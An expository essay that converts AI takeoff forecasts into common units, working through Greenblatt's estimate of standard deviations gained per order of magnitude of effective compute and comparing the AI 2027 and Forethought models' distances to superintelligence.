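A forecast of 6 OOMs of effective compute and a forecast of ASI describe different events, and reaching one does not imply reaching the other. Comparing them requires an estimate of how far an AI moves ahead of human experts each time effective compute grows tenfold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed one in a June 2025 post, which he called more speculative and confusing than his usual work. He attached "huge error bars" to its main number.

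### What one order of magnitude buys

A company that improves its algorithms can run more copies of its AI, run each copy faster, or make each copy smarter. Greenblatt guesses that each OOM of effective compute could buy all of the following at once:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- either a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals or a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs)

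The last item gives two ways to measure quality. In the rank version, moving from 1,000th best to 100th best in a profession is a tenfold improvement. Once an AI is the best, Greenblatt imagines several Earths, so another tenfold improvement makes it as good as the best person across ten Earths.

He starts counting when AI fully automates AI research, meaning that a company could keep only five or ten of its human researchers and slow down by less than 5%. He guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets the 50 by multiplying four advantages and rounding down: working around the clock (3), thinking faster (5), coordinating better (2), and varying the compute spent on each step or switching to a cheaper, faster model (2). Each copy would be about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world and, after some time to adapt, about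 as good as the hundredth-best person in similar professions.

Greenblatt's median forecast for the following year is 6 OOMs. The quantity of labour then grows as follows:

copies = 20,000 × 3⁶ ≈ 15 million

speed = 50 × 1.25⁶ ≈ 190 times human speed

He rounds these to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equal to 4 billion human workers. Without the rounding, the total is about 2.8 billion.

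### Six orders of magnitude in both versions

The table tracks the quality of each copy in a research field other than AI. It assumes a profession of two million people, as in Greenblatt's example. An AI 4 SDs above the median would rank about 63rd, close to the hundredth place where the rank version starts.

| OOMs gained | Rank version | SDs above median, SD version | Equivalent rank, SD version |
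|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100th best | 4.0 | 63rd best |
| 1 | 5th best | 5.2 | Best of 5 Earths |
| 2 | Best of 4 Earths | 6.4 | Best of 6,400 Earths |
| 3 | Best of 80 Earths | 7.6 | Best of 34 million Earths |
| 4 | Best of 1,600 Earths | 8.8 | Best of 700 billion Earths |
| 6 | Best of 640,000 Earths | 11.2 | Best of about 10²² Earths |

The two versions part because they assume different tails, the tail being the far end of a distribution where very few people are. In the rank version, the share of people who outperform the AI falls 20-fold with every OOM, so after n OOMs it is

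starting share × 20^(−n).

This is an exponential tail. On a normal curve, the share of people more than s SDs above the median falls roughly as e^(−s²/2), so each further SD improves rank by a larger factor than the last. Because s rises steadily with n, the exponent grows with the square of n. For an AI at 1.5 SDs, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank about 19-fold, almost the same as in the rank version. The same gain improves rank about 1,000-fold at 5 SDs and about 370,000-fold at 10.

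The best person on 640,000 Earths would be about 7.1 SDs above the median. Six OOMs therefore put the AI about 2 SDs ahead of the best living human in the rank version and about 6 SDs ahead in the SD version.

Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, although he thinks rank may describe progress better near the top of the human range. He uses Go to argue against rank beyond that range. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point at which AI first beats the best human, and he expects it to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. In the rank version, 3 OOMs would only bring it level with the best player from 8,000 Earths, and matching the best from a billion would take about 7 OOMs. In the SD version, 3 OOMs would be enough to match the best from a billion. The argument is weaker if the true gap is near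 8 OOMs, because both versions then allow for a program that strong.

Nobody can check the comparison with a billion Earths. Greenblatt puts the limit of human ability at about 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, so an AI at 11 would be more capable than any human could be, though perhaps not by a huge margin on most tasks.

### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt draws on four comparisons, which give very different answers.

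| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

For the exams, he converted each model's percentile among human test takers into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (a test for graduate school applicants), 1.2 on the law school admission test, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average is 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's effective compute, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. Individual exams give a wider range. The SAT result, for example, implies only 0.3 SDs per OOM if the increase was 1.5 OOMs.

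The second comparison uses OpenAI's early reasoning models. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a mathematics contest, each model did about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar step from o1-preview to o1. But he counts only reinforcement learning compute. If o3 had used equal amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining, its total would have been only about twice that of o1-preview, and the 2 SD gain would equal almost 7 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt expects the correction to be mild, because the earlier models had received far too little reinforcement learning for contest problems and most of the gain came from adding more.

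AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs from slightly less than three times the compute, or more than 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt lowers the figure because measuring progress within one run can make it look too fast, and because he recalls Go programs crossing the human range more slowly. He thinks the gain might be close to 1 SD per OOM for a program that could not search through possible moves while playing.

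The highest estimate comes from people. A brain one SD larger than average is about 12% larger, and its owner scores about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size would be about 20 such steps, which gives

20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs per OOM.

This treats brain size as equivalent to training compute. Developers who make a model ten times as large usually also train it on about ten times as much data. That takes 100 times the compute, which halves the result to 3 SDs per OOM. The calculation also extends a correlation among ordinary people to a brain larger than any human's. Davidson used a similar extrapolation for his effective FLOP gap, and it works out at 4 to 8 SDs per OOM.

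The choice between 1 and 6 depends largely on whether future AI will improve with scale as language models have or as brains seem to. Before modern language models existed, AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* raised the possibility that human intelligence scales much better with hardware than existing algorithms do, in which case AI that works more like human intelligence could cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Greenblatt gives more weight to the results from machine learning, but the brain comparison raises his estimate above 1, to 1.2. That estimate applies only after AI has automated AI research. He thought the gain per OOM was probably substantially lower for the models of 2025.

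### More recent crossings of the human range

The language models in Greenblatt's comparisons date from 2022 to 2025, and all of them are now obsolete. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* covers a longer period. It uses results from people who took the same benchmarks as AI models to add groups of people to the single scale on which Ho and colleagues placed those models. The lab left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

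| Human group | Position on the scale | When the best AI models drew level |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

By this measure, AI took about 14 months to go from matching average people to matching skilled generalists, and another 15 to match domain experts. The step from domain expert to top performer is twice as large and is projected to take 29 months.

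These dates give a rate per OOM under some assumptions. If effective compute grows by 1 to 1.4 OOMs a year, it grows by 2.4 to 3.4 OOMs in 29 months. If a top performer is also 3 SDs above the typical expert, AI gains 0.9 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. This agrees well with Greenblatt's result, but the 3 SD figure is a guess. The lab's top performers range from the top 5% of test takers, who start at 1.6 SDs, to winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. If the group is anywhere from 1.6 to 4.9 SDs above the typical expert, the rate is 0.5 to 2 SDs per OOM. Most groups also have only two to four benchmark results.

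A reader of Greenblatt's post found a more direct measurement in a virology test that ranks AI models against human experts. GPT-4 Turbo did better than 43% of the experts, and o3, released one and a half to two years later, did better than 94%. That is a gain of 1.7 SDs, or roughly 0.7 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, assuming the same growth in effective compute.

Progress has been faster since then. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's capability index, shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150 on this scale, so the best score rose by about 12 points a year before GPT-5 and about 19 points a year after it. At the newer pace, AI would match top performers before October 2027. The gain per OOM may not have risen, though, because effective compute may also have grown faster.

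The gain may also depend on what companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this measure, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

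### How many orders of magnitude ASI would take

The AI Futures Project's definition places ASI at about 14.7 SDs above the median of two million trained SAT takers. Greenblatt's example profession also has two million members, so his starting level of 4 SDs fits on the same scale. The remaining distance is 10.7 SDs, and at his rate

10.7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 9 OOMs.

This calculation combines one forecaster's rate with another group's threshold and is not a forecast by either. It implies that Greenblatt's median of 6 OOMs in the first year would fall about 3 OOMs short of ASI.

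| SDs gained per OOM | OOMs needed for ASI | Position after 6 OOMs, SDs above median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 1.8 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 22.0 |
| 6.0 | 1.8 | 40.0 |

At 3 SDs per OOM, which is well within the range of Greenblatt's evidence, AI would go far past the threshold in the first year. Reaching it in that year would take a rate of about 1.8 SDs per OOM. The starting level matters much less than the rate, because an AI that began 1 SD higher would need only 0.8 fewer OOMs at Greenblatt's rate.

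Whether an AI's lead is measured in SDs or by rank matters more than any plausible change in the rate of improvement per OOM. Only about one person in 10⁴⁸ would reach 14.7 SDs above the mean. An AI that started at hundredth place in two million, and whose rank improved 20-fold with each OOM of effective compute, would need about 34 OOMs to match that person.

Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling for software 6 to 16 OOMs beyond ASARA. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is about a 70% chance that software alone can provide 9 OOMs. The 34 OOMs of the rank version would also require an enormous increase in hardware.

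Greenblatt also suggests a way to estimate the lead without effective compute. If AI takes two years to go from the level of an AI company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of perhaps 3 SDs, then five more years of progress at the same pace would cover two and a half such gaps, or 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 SDs from his main method. However, AI may already be speeding up research while it crosses that gap. If it crosses in one year because progress is three times as fast as normal, the gap represents three years of ordinary progress, and five years of ordinary progress would add only 5 SDs. An AI that started at 4 SDs would end the year at 11.5 SDs in the first case and 9 SDs in the second, both short of ASI.

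Such AI could still be important without reaching ASI. Greenblatt thinks the billions of virtual workers at the end of his first year would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within another year, technology as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom), though he says he is very uncertain about this.

### The AI Futures Model's conversion

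The AI Futures Project's model contains a conversion of its own, but only for research taste. Lifland's median values imply a rate that can be set beside Greenblatt's. Each OOM of effective compute improves taste by 0.248 OOMs. The best of 1,000 researchers, at 3.1 SDs, has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, so an SD is worth log₁₀(3.7) ÷ 3.1, or 0.183 OOMs of taste. Dividing gives

0.248 ÷ 0.183 ≈ 1.35 SDs per OOM.

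The agreement with Greenblatt's 1.2 is not independent confirmation, because both estimates rely on how earlier models crossed the human range and Lifland commented on a draft of Greenblatt's post. The SDs also differ, since the AI Futures Project compares AI with the researchers at one company.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 6.2 SDs above a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a gap that takes about 4.6 OOMs of effective compute to close at 1.35 SDs per OOM. The result is nearly the same with Greenblatt's rate and the wider scale. If the company employs the best 1,000 of two million people, a SIAR is at about 10 SDs on that scale, and an AI starting at 4.5 SDs in AI research would need about 4.6 OOMs to reach that level. On either calculation, the median first year would produce a SIAR but not an ASI.

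In the AI Futures Model, the rate affects the speed of progress as well as the distance. Faster gains in taste lower b, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the previous one.

| SDs of taste per OOM | OOMs from SAR to SIAR | b, with research taste alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.35 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.74 |

These figures hold Lifland's other median values fixed. Raising the rate from 1.35 to 3 more than halves the distance and also makes the takeoff speed up instead of slow down, so an error in the rate affects the duration in two ways.

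The step from research taste to general ability is much less certain. One input is the number of jumps an AI must make beyond SAR to become a TED-AI, where each jump is as large as the one from the median researcher to the best. Nobody has measured this number. At 1.35 SDs per OOM, each jump requires about 2.3 OOMs of effective compute.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guess was that going from SIAR to ASI would take 1.5 jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. At 4.6 OOMs per jump, that is about 7 OOMs, with a wide 80% interval of about 1 to 34. The median puts ASI 11.5 OOMs beyond SAR, somewhat further than the 9 OOMs from Greenblatt's rate. The project has since changed its definition of ASI, so the two totals need not match exactly.

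Researchers have begun to measure taste. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes a test of whether AI can predict which approaches will yield insights or improvements before anyone tries them. The test uses how quickly papers gain citations as a proxy for the right answer, but citations also reflect fashion and authors' fame. Better tests could replace the assumed rate for AI research with a measured one, though they would not show how well an AI with excellent research taste performs as a lawyer or accountant.

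### Uneven skills and uneven returns

Greenblatt applies one rate to every field, but AI's skills advance at different rates. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the lab's single scale with four. One covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent models. The other three gave very different results at the end of August 2026.

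| Skill | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below domain experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

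The dates are fragile because only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score, and four of the lab's ten runs settled on a different solution. In that solution, AI was still below average people on abstract puzzles but about to pass every human group on long practical tasks. The scientific scale also rewards broad recall. Every model on it since 2023 is above the human groups, although the early ones could not do a scientist's job.

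Other evidence suggests that AI improves in most areas, but at different rates. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* found consistent gains on every observable dimension. Progress can also be abrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Assuming a constant number of SDs per OOM would miss such a jump.

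Uneven progress across jobs matters a great deal for ASI, which must have the doubled lead in 95% of remote jobs. Suppose AI gains 1.8 SDs per OOM in half of these jobs and 0.6 in the other half. The average is still 1.2, which would put the threshold at 9 OOMs, but the first half would reach it after 6 OOMs and the second after 18. At 9 OOMs, AI would be only halfway to the threshold in the second half.

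A given lead in SDs is also worth more in some fields than in others. Greenblatt suggests estimating this by comparing good professionals, at about 2 SDs, with the very best. In AI research, the best people seem to get much more out of a given amount of compute than the median researcher, so he does not expect returns to fall off immediately. A small AI Futures Project survey (12 responses) supports this, finding that an extra SD was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as between the median and the best. But six SDs beyond the best human is a longer extrapolation than the whole human range, and returns could collapse just past the end of the data. In a field where that happened, an AI could meet the definition of ASI but be hardly more useful than the best human.

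### Copies or quality

Greenblatt's mix uses part of each OOM to obtain 3.75 times as much labour (3 × 1.25). A company that cared only about reaching ASI might try to use all of each OOM to improve quality instead. He thinks this would raise the gain only to about 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, because many algorithmic advances make an AI cheaper or faster without making it smarter. ASI would then take about 8 OOMs instead of 9, which is still more than his median forecast for the first year.

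There are also reasons to want more copies. Some work divides easily among many workers and benefits less from greater intelligence. A company trying to fit several generations of AI into one year would also need shorter training runs, which favour smaller, faster models. However, Greenblatt mostly sets aside advances that make an AI smarter but need much more compute to run, and these could shift the mix towards fewer, better copies.

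Davidson has used Greenblatt's rate to check how much smarter AI speeds up research in the Forethought model. His median inputs imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research progress 4 times as fast. When he combined Greenblatt's rate with the AI 2027 survey of researchers, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times, which he took as a sign that he might have given quality improvements too much weight. The check is rough because Greenblatt allocates part of each tenfold increase in compute to more copies and faster AI, and using all of it for quality would narrow the difference.

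The mix matters most when an endpoint counts the total work AI can do, as Google DeepMind's does. If the work divided perfectly, the 2.8 billion virtual workers at the end of Greenblatt's first year could do in under two hours what 50,000 experts do in a decade. Adding copies brings a company closer to the AI Futures Project's ASI only if those copies help develop a smarter AI.

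## A worked conversion: AI 2027 against the Forethought model

Few researchers have tried to convert one takeoff forecast into the units of another. Davidson and Houlden do it in a footnote that restates AI 2027's takeoff as years of AI progress. They conclude that AI 2027 fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and that their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress. They stress that the calculation is very rough.

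### The footnote step by step

In AI 2027's median forecast, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in November, eight months later. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance between them as follows:

1. They treat the SC as roughly equal to ASARA, their own start point.
2. They take the median researcher at an AI company to be about the 1,000th best in the world. Going from the median to the best is then a thousandfold improvement in rank.
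3. A SIAR's lead over the best researcher is twice that gap, which makes it a millionfold improvement in rank (1,000 × 1,000).
4. ASARA matches the company's average researcher. They guess that this is about 100-fold below the best.
5. The whole distance is therefore 100 × 1,000,000, or a 100-million-fold improvement in rank.
6. Under Greenblatt's rule, each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute improves rank 20-fold. Since 20⁶ is 64 million, the distance is about 6 OOMs.
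7. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so 6 OOMs equal six years of progress.

AI 2027 takes five more months to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI). Davidson and Houlden suppose that this last step is worth another four years of progress, which brings the total to ten years of progress in 13 months.

Forethought says that six years of progress in eight months is faster than its median but not in the tails. Its published results imply that the chance of this is between 18% and 41%. The upper limit is 41% because six years of progress in eight months requires at least three years in one of the four-month halves, and only 41% of simulations ever have three years in four months. The lower limit is 18% because that share of simulations has ten years of progress in one year. Progress in the model speeds up to a single peak and then slows, so the fastest eight months of such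 a year must contain more than six years of progress.

These percentages are based on the fastest period in each simulation, whenever it begins. AI 2027's 13 months begin with the SC, so the chance of keeping up with AI 2027 from the first day is lower. But in the variant where AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA, the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32%, so the footnote's 20% would rise to about a third.

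### Changing one link at a time

The guess in step 4 looks generous for an average employee. If the logarithm of labour value is normally distributed and the best of 1,000 researchers is worth 6.25 times the median, a ratio borrowed from AI 2027's survey, the mean is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the median, and nearly 40% of the staff are better than average. If the median researcher ranks 1,000th in the world, the average one ranks about 760th, and the distance to a SIAR rises to 6.8 OOMs.

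Replacing rank with SDs can move the result either way. Among 1,000 researchers at one company, a SIAR is at 9.3 SDs and the average researcher at 0.3. At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, the distance is 7.5 OOMs, or 7 if ASARA starts at 0.9 SDs. Among two million people, however, the 1,000th best is at 3.3 SDs, the 100th best at 3.9 and the best at 4.9. Doubling the gap between the 1,000th and the best puts a SIAR at about 8.1 SDs, which leaves only 3.5 OOMs. (The earlier figure of 10 SDs came from doubling the gap on the company's own scale.)

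The growth rate matters too. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt estimates, 6 OOMs take 5.1 years instead of six.

The start points also differ in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an SC to make research 5 times as fast, while Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for ASARA is 8 times. On AI 2027's assumptions, going from 5 to 8 times takes about two months, so only six of the eight months remain after ASARA.

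Each row of the table changes one assumption. The fourth column comes from running the Forethought model with every input at its median. The last column uses the constant-speed shortcut, which nearly reproduces the model's one-year results but probably underestimates the chance for shorter periods.

| Assumption changed | Years of progress to SIAR | Time in AI 2027 | Time in Forethought's median run | Rough chance of AI 2027's pace |
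|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the footnote) | 6.0 | 8 months | 26 months | 21% |
| ASARA starts as the 760th best | 6.8 | 8 months | Almost 5 years | 16% |
| SDs among 1,000 researchers | 7.5 | 8 months | Almost 14 years | 13% |
| SDs among two million people | 3.5 | 8 months | 9 months | 40% |
| 15-fold growth a year | 5.1 | 8 months | 16 months | 27% |
| AI 2027's clock starts at ASARA | 6.0 | 6 months | 26 months | 10% |
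| 3 SDs per OOM among 1,000 researchers | 3.0 | 8 months | 7 months | 46% |

The times in the fourth column rise steeply because progress slows as software approaches its ceiling, which is 11 years of progress away at the median. In every row that uses rank, AI 2027 is at least twice as fast as Forethought's median run, even when the starting level or growth rate changes. When SDs are used instead, AI 2027 is far faster if the SDs are those of one company's researchers, but only slightly faster if they are those of two million people.

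A higher rate of improvement per OOM could reverse the result. Forethought's median run produces about 3.2 years of progress in eight months, so AI 2027 is faster only if reaching a SIAR takes more progress than that. On the company's scale, it takes less than 3.2 years of progress once AI gains more than 2.8 SDs per OOM. On the wider scale, the threshold is about 1.3, just above Greenblatt's best guess of 1.2, and some of his evidence suggests rates as high as 6.

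The four years for the last step are even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median for it was 1.5 times the jump from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to SIAR. In the footnote's units, that jump is a millionfold improvement in rank, or 4.6 OOMs, so the last step would require about 7 OOMs. On that estimate, AI 2027 would fit 13 years of progress into 13 months. Only 30% of Forethought's simulations have a ceiling high enough for 13 years of progress at any speed, and probably only a few per cent would reach that much that quickly.

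At the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, 0.3 jumps, the last step takes only 1.4 OOMs. The total becomes 7.4 years, and the chance of matching AI 2027 rises to roughly 31%. The footnote's 20% therefore depends heavily on a number that Davidson and Houlden assumed.

### AI 2027's own distances

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gaps between milestones in human research time rather than effective compute. For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI's help, with a fixed staff and fixed hardware. They then divided that time by the speed-up from AI, which they called the AI R&D progress multiplier.

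| Step | Human-only time, median | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, if there is a gap | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1 million years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, so the first step would take no time. Otherwise, developers might only need new training environments, which would take people about two years. If those environments needed more compute, or if the SC lacked something basic such as the ability to learn from little data, they expected about five years.

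The 19 years follow from a rule of diminishing returns. Suppose that humanity has done ten years' worth of research when AI first matches the median researcher at an AI company, and needs another five to reach SAR. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5. A SIAR is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so total research has to grow by 1.5², or 2.25:

15 × 2.25 − 15 ≈ 19 years.

If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years (20 × 2² − 20). Doubling one guess triples the answer, which helps explain the very wide intervals.

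The multipliers come from separate estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an SC to make coding about 100 times as fast, but thought researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimated the gains from concentrating computing power on the best project, running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and designing better experiments. They deducted a little because copies of one AI share blind spots. The combined multiplier was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

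The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a SAR, which AI 2027 rejects as too high in favor of two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. The first estimate multiplies three gains: 7 from working 30 times as fast, 3 from having 30 times as many workers, and 2.5 from making every worker as good as the best. It then reduces the product to 26 because the copies lack diversity. A SIAR's research taste is worth about ten times a SAR's, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The further factor of 8 for ASI is a guess.

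If the multiplier rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as AI covers N human-only years of progress, the step takes

N × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁) years.

This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years for the three steps. The last two match Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulated medians, and the first is slightly longer because it leaves out the 15% chance of no gap. The median for the last step is therefore two months, although the median dates for SIAR and ASI are five months apart. The total of 13 months is a true median because the forecast fixes the SC's arrival in March 2027.

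### Years with fixed and growing inputs

The human-only medians add up to 23 years from SC to SIAR and 118 years from SC to ASI, while the footnote gives six and ten years for the same distances. The figures are compatible because they use different kinds of year. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, the same staff works on ever harder problems with the same hardware, so each year brings less progress than the one before. Recent AI progress has stayed roughly steady because companies kept adding researchers and chips. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explains that five years of progress means five more years of those inputs growing at the same rate.

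If research effort starts at one unit a year and doubles every year, the total work done in T years is (2ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln 2 units. The total reaches 23 units after 4.1 years and 118 after 6.4 years. If effort grows by 50% a year instead, it takes 5.8 years to reach 23 units and 9.6 years to reach 118.

The footnote's six and ten years need another correction before they can be compared with the second pair, which looks similar. AI 2027's human-only years contain only software progress, while compute supplies half the progress in each of Davidson and Houlden's years. Their six and ten years therefore equal 12 and 20 years of software progress.

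These figures would match AI 2027's human-only times if research effort grew by only about 10% to 15% a year, but it has grown much faster. In the computer-vision data that Davidson and Houlden use, efficiency doubled about every nine months, and it doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. This implies that the number of researchers doubled roughly every 13 months. At that rate, AI 2027's distances are about 4 and 7 years of software progress, or 2 and 3.3 years of overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore place SIAR and ASI only about a third as far away as the footnote does, measured by the research effort required.

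### A second conversion, through research speed

AI 2027's multipliers allow another conversion that doesn't use rank or SDs. In the Forethought model, each doubling of software doubles the supply of AI labour. If improvements get no harder to find, this makes research 2ᵖ times as fast. With the median p of 0.3, research speed doubles once for every 3.3 doublings of software.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier on research speed rises from 5 at the superhuman coder (SC) to 250 at the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). That 50-fold increase is 5.6 doublings of research speed, which corresponds to 19 doublings of software. At eight software doublings per year of progress, SIAR is 2.4 years of progress beyond SC. By the same method, ASI is 3.6 years of progress beyond SC.

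| Method of conversion | SC to SIAR | SC to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| The footnote, through rank | 6 years of progress | 10 years of progress |
| Human-only research effort | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| Research speed | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Forethought's median run over the same time | 3.2 years in 8 months | 4.6 years in 13 months |

When the two forecasts are linked by research speed, AI 2027 is slightly slower than Forethought's median run. The result depends on p, but even at 0.15, the lowest value in Davidson and Houlden's range, the distance to SIAR is 4.7 years, less than the six years in the footnote.

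The methods give different results because the two teams disagree about how much a smarter AI speeds up research. Davidson's median inputs imply that ten times the effective compute makes research 4 times as fast. Six OOMs would then make it about 4,000 times as fast, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only a 50-fold speedup between SC and SIAR. So either a SIAR is less than 6 OOMs beyond the SC, or each OOM speeds up research less than Forethought assumes.

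The footnote therefore supports only the conclusion that AI 2027's median takeoff is within the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. That takeoff is faster than their median under Greenblatt's rank rule, but not under their own assumptions about research speed. The 20% figure is too sensitive to the method to measure how far apart the two forecasts are.

### Other attempts to connect the models

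Other researchers have mostly compared the models' assumptions instead of their endpoints. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their value for r, the returns to research, with Davidson's. In their main example, total research grows from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings, while research becomes about five times as fast, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. They attribute the gap mainly to a different view of how much new capabilities are worth, as opposed to doing the same things more efficiently.

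The two values of r measure slightly different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings of research speed, while Davidson and Houlden count doublings of software measured in parallel labour. With p at 0.3, a doubling of research speed takes 3.3 doublings of software, so the difference in assumed returns is larger than the difference between 4 and 1.2.

The AI Futures Project avoided converting units by running AI 2027's start and end milestones in its own later model, which gave the 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. This is the cleanest method, but it requires a model that contains those milestones. The Forethought model has no separate measure of research taste, so it can't predict when an AI becomes a SIAR. The AI Futures Project considers Forethought's unit, the number of parallel workers, much less natural than the quality of research taste.

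In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) also questions whether more copies of an AI can substitute for a better one. A model that measures all research in one unit implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher, which he finds implausible. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1. His point estimates of these returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

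Tadepalli relates his work to the Forethought and AI Futures models through these returns. He sets no milestone like SIAR or ASI, so his results don't give a duration to compare with theirs. His results suggest that converting a distance into a single number of OOMs hides an important distinction, since the same number could consist mostly of better abilities or mostly of cheaper copies.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says that models that track only efficiency describe a "labour explosion", and that modelling an intelligence explosion remains an important gap. Working out when such a model reaches superintelligence requires an outside estimate, such as the one Davidson and Houlden took from Greenblatt.

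Ord also points to generation time, the time a company needs to use one AI to produce the next. In the Forethought model's units, the footnote's ten years of progress equal 80 doublings of software, or one doubling every five days for 13 months. If each generation took at least a month, every new AI would have to be worth about 70 times as many parallel workers as the one before.
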